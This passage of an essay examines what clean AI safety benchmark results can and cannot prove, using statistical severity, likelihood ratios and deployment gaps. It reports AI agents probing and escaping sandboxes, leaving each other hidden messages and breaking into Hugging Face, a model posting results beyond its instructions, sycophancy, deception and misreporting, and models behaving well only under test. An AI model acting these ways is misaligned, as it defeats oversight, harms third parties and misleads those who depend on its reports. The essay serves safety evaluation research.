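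Mayo and Spanos describe Ms Rosy, who ignores this difference. She tests whether an average, such as the concentration of lead in people's blood, is above 12. Her sample gives 12.3, which is too close to 12 to be statistically significant, so she concludes that the true average is no higher than 12.1. But if it were 12.1, she would have had an 84% chance of a reading no higher than 12.3, so her claim has a severity of 0.16. With the same reading, the weaker claim that the average is no higher than 13 has a severity of 0.9997. A developer who concludes from a clean benchmark that "the model doesn't do this" is making Ms Rosy's mistake. The developer can correct it by stating which harm rates the result rules out.

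### The rule of three

To find those rates, fix the severity at 0.95 and solve for the harm rate *u* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

*(1 − u)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *u*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *u* is small, ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u*, so *u* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal treatment to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. With 520 prompts, the rule gives a *u* of 0.58% and the exact equation gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

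A harm rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million queries. The clean result can't rule out that many at the usual 95% standard, though it doesn't predict them. The figure also assumes that the queries resemble the test prompts, but most users don't send harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common that request is in real use. Hateful or toxic requests made up about 1.4 in 1,000 of the real conversations the paper used. If the 0.57% applied only to those requests, the bound would fall from 5,700 to about 8 harmful outputs in a million queries.

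Developers rarely publish a bound like this, though readers can work it out from two numbers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without a confidence interval. A developer can report the same test result as "0 harmful outputs" or "at most 1 in 174", but readers are much less likely to misread the second.

### Where severity and the likelihood ratio disagree

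Mayo credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with the "law of likelihood" in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a chapter of her book on statistical inference. The law is roughly that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable.

For a clean result, severity and the likelihood ratio can be two ways of expressing the same probability. A model that never produces harm is certain to pass, while one with a harm rate of 1% has a probability of about 0.0054 of passing all 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 186 to 1 in favour of the harmless model, and the severity of 0.995 is 1 − 1/186. But "below 1%" also includes a model with a harm rate of 0.9%, and a clean result barely distinguishes that model from one at 1%.

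| Harm rate of the safe model | Likelihood ratio of 0 in 520, against a rate of 1% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | 230 |
| 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.9% | 1.7 | 2,281 |

The severity of the claim "below 1%" is 0.995 in every row. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object to this feature of Mayo's account, arguing that her definition ignores how specific a claim's predictions are and which alternatives it competes with. A single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but a large sample is needed to favour the 90% claim over "fewer than 80% are white". On their view, a developer who claims a harm rate close to zero makes a riskier prediction than one who claims "below 1%", and deserves more credit if it comes true.

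This seems right if the developer can say what a safe model's harm rate would be. Often nobody knows that rate, and in those cases severity has the advantage of not requiring it.

Severity also doesn't account for base rates. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 comparable models has a harm rate of zero and the rest have a rate of 1%. After a clean result on 520 prompts, the probability that the model is one of the harmless ones is still only about 16%. The claim "below 1%" has passed with a severity of 0.995 but is probably false. Mayo and Spanos would not see this as a problem, since they say severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. But a developer comparing the expected losses from release and delay needs a probability, so severity can't replace the likelihood ratio and the prior in that decision. Severity is more useful to an outsider who distrusts the developer's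 prior and wants to know what the test could have detected.

The two approaches also disagree about whether a tester's plan for when to stop matters when the data are identical. Suppose the first 519 outputs are harmless and the 520th is harmful. One tester planned to stop after 520 outputs, and another planned to stop at the first harmful one. Both get the same likelihood ratio for any two harm rates. But the severity of "below 1%" is about 0.966 for the first tester and 0.995 for the second, because the results that would have counted as worse depend on the plan. The statistician Richard Royall, who defended the likelihood approach, answered "But it's a law!" when Mayo challenged him with a case about stopping, as she recalls in her blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014).

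The difference is small in that example, but it can be large when a tester repeats the test until the model passes. A model with a 1% harm rate has about an 80% chance of passing at least once in up to 300 separate tests of 520 prompts each. If the developer publishes only the pass, its severity is about 0.2, not 0.995. A defender of the likelihood approach can reply that the harmful outputs in the discarded tests are also evidence, and that counting them would defeat the claim. Both sides therefore have reason to want every run published.

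*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* mathematically examines another limitation of a fixed standard such as 0.95. Severity doesn't converge as the sample grows unless the tester also raises the standard. If a model's true rate is exactly at the limit, a tester who keeps the standard at 0.95 will wrongly clear it up to 5% of the time, however many prompts she uses.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

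Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, uses likelihood ratios to calculate how large a clean test must be. The calculation compares an unsafe model with a safe one that has half its harm rate, since developers often report improvements of about that size. To shift the odds towards safety by a given factor, the number of clean prompts must be at least

*n = ln(factor) / ln[(1 − safe rate) / (1 − unsafe rate)]*

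| Unsafe rate | To double the odds | To raise them tenfold | To raise them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Recalculating these figures from the formula gives the same results. If a harm is ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger to raise the odds by the same factor. A clean result on AdvBench raises the odds at least tenfold when the unsafe rate is 1%, but only by a factor of about 1.3 when the rate is 0.1%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a developer could reasonably run. A clean result on a test of that size can't double the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%.

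If a harm is that rare, Kaur concludes, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and look for a different kind of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons, for example, is that rare in any model, because nobody has reliable figures. Kaur also criticises people who dismiss benchmarks altogether, since a few hundred prompts can show a good deal about common harms.

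The numbers in the table depend heavily on the harm rate assumed for the safe model, which is half the unsafe model's rate. The developer would need about half as many prompts if the safe model's rate were zero, and about five times as many if it were nine-tenths of the unsafe model's rate. The claim that AdvBench can raise the odds of safety tenfold is therefore incomplete without the harm rates assumed for both models.

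Kaur also asks whether one harmful output in 520 would be stronger evidence than none. If the unsafe model's rate of harmful outputs is 0.1%, a clean result favours the safe model by about 1.3 to 1, while a single harmful output favours the unsafe one by about 1.5 to 1. The single harmful output is the stronger evidence only when the unsafe model's rate is below about 0.13%.

At a failure rate of 0.2%, a clean result favours the safe model by 1.7 to 1 and a single failure favours the unsafe one by 1.2 to 1, so the clean result is stronger evidence. But above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the safe model, because an unsafe one would probably have failed more than once. Kaur reports that at 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but at that rate both results favour the safe model, by 13.7 to 1 and 6.8 to 1 respectively.

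How much a single failure shows also depends on the harm rate assumed for the safe model. Kaur's safe model has half the harm rate of the unsafe one, so a single failure is at most twice as likely with the unsafe model as with the safe one. For the worst harms, people often use "safe" to mean something closer to never producing the harm, and by that standard one genuine failure shows that the model is unsafe.

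### An attack that works on everything

A developer can learn more from each trial by using a better attack. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold (0.9/0.1). Getting the same increase from a benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

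Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, perhaps because the scoring rule counts harmless answers as harmful. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5, and five independent failures multiply them by less than eight. If an attack succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence about safety. Yet all these attacks have the same 90% success rate against unsafe models, which is the figure red-teamers are most likely to advertise.

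To estimate that figure, testers need a positive control, a model they already know will produce the harm when properly elicited. They run the same procedure on the control and record how often it succeeds. Without this step, an attack that fails against a new model might be one that never works on any model. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Testers also need an estimate for models they know to be acceptable, which is harder to get because they must first establish that a model is acceptable.

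A control can also be too easy. A helpful-only model, which lacks the usual safeguards, doesn't hide what it can do, whereas a model that recognises tests might. If the campaign works on 90% of controls but would work on only 30% of the models the developer is worried about, its failure multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.3 instead of 9. The best control for Q would be a model trained to behave well only during tests.

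Testers can also exaggerate the evidence by counting each message as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting over, preferably with a different expert who hasn't seen the first one's notes.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a smaller number of templates. If a model refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse 24 rewordings of it, so the 25 prompts tell the developer less than 25 unrelated ones would. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect:

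*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts in a family and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.9% by the rule of three.

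Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. With the same figures, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. The approximation was too pessimistic here, but clustering still doubled the bound compared with independent prompts. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, the developer would have only about 21 independent trials, and the bound would be about 13%.

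It can be hard to tell from a published result what the developer counted. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, so the rate that matters most to them is the share of responses that are harmful, which can't be calculated from the card.

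The share of requests that draw a harmful answer can depend heavily on how many answers a tester samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get round their safeguards. When they took one answer per request, built from the most likely word at each step, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

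A model that almost always refuses a harmful request will sometimes answer it if one user asks thousands of times or millions of users each ask once. Sampling more answers can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B in small samples, but to more requests once testers sampled over 1,000 answers per request.

### A million years of testing

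Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before today's language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls. Designers may want the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight to be no more than 1 in a billion, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

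Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the faults they find early. As programmers remove bugs, the remaining ones tend to show up less often, and a line through these falling rates predicts how many more fixes the program needs. For one experimental program, the line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, so testers could estimate how many fixes the program needed but couldn't find all the bugs in a practical amount of time.

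The rule of three also implies that self-driving cars need very long road tests. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 2,000 would take less than eight months, but if the software changed substantially during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

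Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can speed up testing by running many copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that a similar speedup lets testing show very high reliability when a system rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. But someone or something also has to judge every output, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing it. An insult is easy to spot, but an expert might need days to decide whether a laboratory protocol would work.

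Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, while recognising that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

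### What a strong prior can do

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the same limit in Bayesian terms. If an assessor starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and it then runs for some time without failing, she should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Likewise, if every harm rate is equally likely before testing, a model that has answered 520 benchmark prompts without harm has about a 50% chance of answering the next 520 without harm, and about 1 chance in 1,900 of answering the next million without harm.

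An assessor with a strong prior can claim much more, but most of her confidence comes from the prior. Suppose she is 90% sure that a model never produces a certain harm, and assumes that if it does, the rate is at least 1 in a million. A clean result on 520 prompts raises her confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million from 90% to about 90.005%. To reach 99%, she would need a clean result on about 2.4 million prompts.

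Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor can defend. Suppose again that she is 90% sure the model never produces the harm, but can't say how often it would if she is wrong. If she assumed that a harmful model would have a rate of 20%, a clean result would practically rule it out. The least favourable assumption is a rate of about 1 in 500, which is low enough for the model to have a fair chance of passing but high enough to do a lot of damage afterwards. Even under that assumption, the chance that the next output is harmful after a clean result is only about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 522 for someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely.

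If she were 99% sure at the start instead of 90%, the figure would fall to about 1 in 140,000. Starting at 90%, she would need roughly ten times as many clean prompts to reach that figure. Claiming the extra confidence takes no work, so it is tempting to do that instead of running the extra tests.

The method prevents some of this by making her state exactly what she can defend. "Never" might be defensible for a short program that somebody has checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for a language model, given how often Angell and colleagues found harmful answers by asking again. She might be able to defend only "at most 1 in 100,000". A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would be consistent with everything she had stated, so no number of clean tests would let her claim a lower rate. At 1 in 100,000, a million queries would produce about ten harmful outputs.

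### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A clean result records that no harmful output appeared, but not how close the model came to producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this missing information to predict failures that a test was too small to find. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if the tester samples one answer, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

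Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability, *p*, rises as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that if each query is scored on the logarithmic scale −log(−log *p*), the highest score often goes up by the same amount each time the number of queries increases tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

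For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen a clean result, even though the worst query's probability had already risen a hundredfold between 100 and 1,000 queries.

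The researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but on average they were off by a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

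Even a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 50 can alert a developer to a harm that a clean result would have missed. But most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

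When harmful answers are rare, estimating their probability by sampling complete answers takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

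Their method also showed how much the chance of a harmful answer depends on wording. They asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to produce one, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Nobody could check the lower figure by ordinary sampling, so its exact value means little, but the gap is too large to ignore. A developer who tests only one wording of each request may have little idea how the model will respond to others.

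Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting how a model will respond to new versions of the same requests is easier than predicting how it will respond to requests on subjects nobody has tested.

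Any such forecast assumes that rare failures are extreme cases of something the test already measures. This is plausible for refusals, where a model may be slightly more likely to answer one wording than another. It is much less plausible for the hidden switch in Srivastava's example, which would produce no near misses to extrapolate from while it was off.

Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users find new uses for it. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be prohibitively expensive.

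## Does behaviour under test represent behaviour in deployment?

A clean result on 520 prompts sets an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, but only for prompts of the same kind. It sets no limit for other kinds of input unless someone can say how they are related to the tested prompts.

Kaur shows this with a hypothetical example in which a model causes harm on exactly one set of inputs, which the test almost never includes but which makes up nearly all of real use. If 1 test input in a million comes from this set, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of showing no harm. If 95% of real inputs come from it, the harm rate in use is 95%.

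The mathematics resembles that of Srivastava's hidden switch, but here the model is bad at something the testers left out, rather than hiding anything. It doesn't need to recognise tests, and it would misbehave in one if the testers happened to give it an input that triggers the failure.

To get from the test to real use, a developer needs a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the two sets of inputs are related. For example, suppose that a share *s* of real inputs is of kinds that the test doesn't cover, and that no other kind of input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test. If *u* is the upper limit on the harm rate in the test, then

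*harm rate in use ≤ k × u + s*

The limit holds because each kind of input that the test covers can contribute at most *k* times as much harm in use as in the test, and at worst every input it doesn't cover causes harm. With *u* at 0.57%, *k* at 10 and *s* at 1%, the limit is 6.7%. With the same *u* and *s*, the limit reaches 100% if *k* is 174 or more, and the test then doesn't rule out any rate of harm. In the construction above, *k* is 950,000.

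A developer can't work out *k* or *s* from the test results. Estimating them requires knowing how people will use the product, and before release much of that is guesswork.

### Benchmark prompts and real queries

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure of similarity used the distinctive words that two texts share, and another used a neural network's representation of their meaning. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to each other was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

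Kaur's comparison of the benchmarks with LMSYS-Chat-1M is weaker evidence than it looks. Any collection on a narrow theme will resemble itself more than it resembles everything people type to a chatbot, and harmful requests ought to differ from ordinary chat. Kaur accepts that the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks. For catastrophic harms, the comparison with real attacks matters most. Angell and colleagues also showed, using reworded requests, that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

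Kaur also found that, by two measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. So a developer can't assume that one benchmark can substitute for another, even when both have the same purpose.

If a developer knows how common each kind of request is, it can correct for part of the mismatch. Yu and colleagues applied their formula for this to Claude 3 Haiku. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests in the self-harm category and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common, so by this formula real use would produce about 800 times as many unrefused ones. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

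The harm a system does also depends on how many people use it. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark of mental health conversations with American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate rests on several rough assumptions about usage, but two products with the same score can clearly do very different amounts of harm.

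Corrections like these address *k* but not *s*, the inputs nobody thought to include. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 covered only risks researchers already understood, usually with predetermined prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of known risks, and only two looked for risks nobody had foreseen.

### A model that outlasted its tests

Tests often leave out long interactions. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks used only single exchanges, with one input and one response. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

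In one case, the model was trying to improve the training of a small language model. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging tool, but the public benchmark's rules asked entrants to post to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, then found one and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

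Testers would have missed this with a ten-minute version of the same task, however many times they repeated it, because running more tests of that length reduces *u*, but the harm was in *s*.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The replays tested the safeguards only on kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

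OpenAI also says that improving the model's results on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. If so, these tests have the link to real use that a developer needs. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it introduced the monitor and the new training at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how well the tests alone predicted the improvement.

### The tested model and the product

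Even if a test's inputs are representative, the system tested may differ from the one people use. Developers usually test a model through the API, but most people use it through a website or an app, which may add its own instructions, web search and moderation.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared two ways of using GPT-5.3 Instant, the API and the ChatGPT website, each with web search on and off. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, which gave 4,812 responses. The percentages of correct answers were:

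| Benchmark and setting | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With search off, the API result predicted the website's accuracy fairly well, to within three percentage points. Search makes it harder to correct for the difference, because on SafetyBench the API did better than the website when search was off and worse when it was on. A developer who tested the API without search and released the website with search would expect 11.5% of answers to be wrong, but 15.6% would be, over a third more.

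Systems with similar average scores can also answer individual questions differently. On SafetyBench without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time and two website responses 8.2% of the time, but an API response and a website response disagreed 10.3% of the time. So some of the disagreement comes from differences between the API and the website, not just from chance.

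Encarnación and colleagues add that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. Their own audit offers little evidence for this, because the model refused only six times, on four questions. On three of those questions, it refused in only one of three attempts. The repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues is much stronger evidence. The audit also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not harm, so it shows that the product can differ from the tested model, but not that the product is more dangerous.

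Behaviour under test and behaviour in deployment may differ more for agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools, gives it memory and prompts it to plan. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Developers who use the answers to predict an agent's behaviour assume that the answers also hold for the same model inside a scaffold.

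In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of office messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, along with an email that mentions the replacement in passing. It would have to notice on its own that it could copy itself, then plan and carry out many small actions, adjusting to the results.

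Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite shows only that scaffolds make models more capable. For example, one simple scaffold raised a model's success rate in a mathematical game from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this doesn't show that the model became more willing to do harm. Other studies they cite are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests when they work as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after standard safety training, a misaligned model behaved well in chat-style tests but not in agentic tasks.

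Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. A questionnaire could be useful even if an agent didn't do exactly what the model had said it would, as long as models with better answers tended to become safer agents. Researchers could test this by giving many models both the questionnaire and realistic tasks. Even then, developers who sell access to a model through an API couldn't test all the scaffolds their customers build.

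### What a score measures

Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also tend to behave like extraverts. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. GPQA, for example, may lack construct validity as a test of scientific reasoning.

SafetyBench has the same weakness when developers use it as evidence of safe behaviour. Kaur classes it as a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correct answer to one of the questions in the audit is "words of neglect, ridicule, or blame", and a model could choose that option and still ridicule a user.

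Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies for proxies. Researchers first turn an idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts, then turn the responses into a number. Halving that number doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they set the thresholds.

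The scorer can also introduce errors. In the mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade the replies, and its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning that the words didn't state. This is worrying in a test about teenagers in distress, who may only hint at what is wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after tests that included real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual test questions and its safety evaluations, which focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff had also tried the update, and a small number of ChatGPT users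 had received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product.

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o generally did well on the test questions that covered behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed these doubts and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

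The A/B test missed the sycophancy because of what it measured, not because of its inputs or the system it tested. It measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people often approve of flattery. A sycophantic model was probably more likely to pass than a candid one. If so, the likelihood ratio was below 1, and the pass should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy. OpenAI made this worse by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals, which trained the model towards part of what the A/B test measured.

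OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The expert testers came closest to predicting it, but none specifically identified sycophancy, and their description, "slightly off", is hard to weigh against a favourable statistic. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases on qualitative evidence of this kind, even when its A/B tests look good.

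### A sandbox that leaked

Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models began to reach the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it with the break-in.

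There had been earlier signs. In May, agents began leaving each other messages in a shared service meant only to supply them with software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day through a different weakness.

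Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The account of May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, although outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its main findings.

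The leak affects both what the agents did and what the evaluation measured. A test of how well an isolated agent can find and exploit weaknesses is hard to interpret if the agents were sharing information and looking for the answers online. The leak also shows that E, the observation that a model did no harm in the test, can be less certain than it seems. Until 19 July, someone who read only the evaluation scores would not have known that the agents had harmed another company. A developer can be nearly certain of E only if its logs cover everywhere the model could act.

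Inferring how a system will behave in deployment from bad test results also requires an assumption that links the two. The models in these evaluations lacked the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automated review that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how a security measure would perform in conditions nobody tested, and the company had already been wrong to trust the sandbox.

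OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack. In it, the company reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the model. That claim may be true, because it covered only ordinary use within the company, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about the evaluation environment too.

### A release that tests stopped

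On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name. These reports rely heavily on one *Wall Street Journal* article. Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much worse the model did.

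Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain said it was hard to balance this against keeping the model within its limits. The long-horizon model had the same problem. A model that gives up easily will often stay within its limits for that reason alone, so its good record is weak evidence that a more persistent successor will stay within them too.

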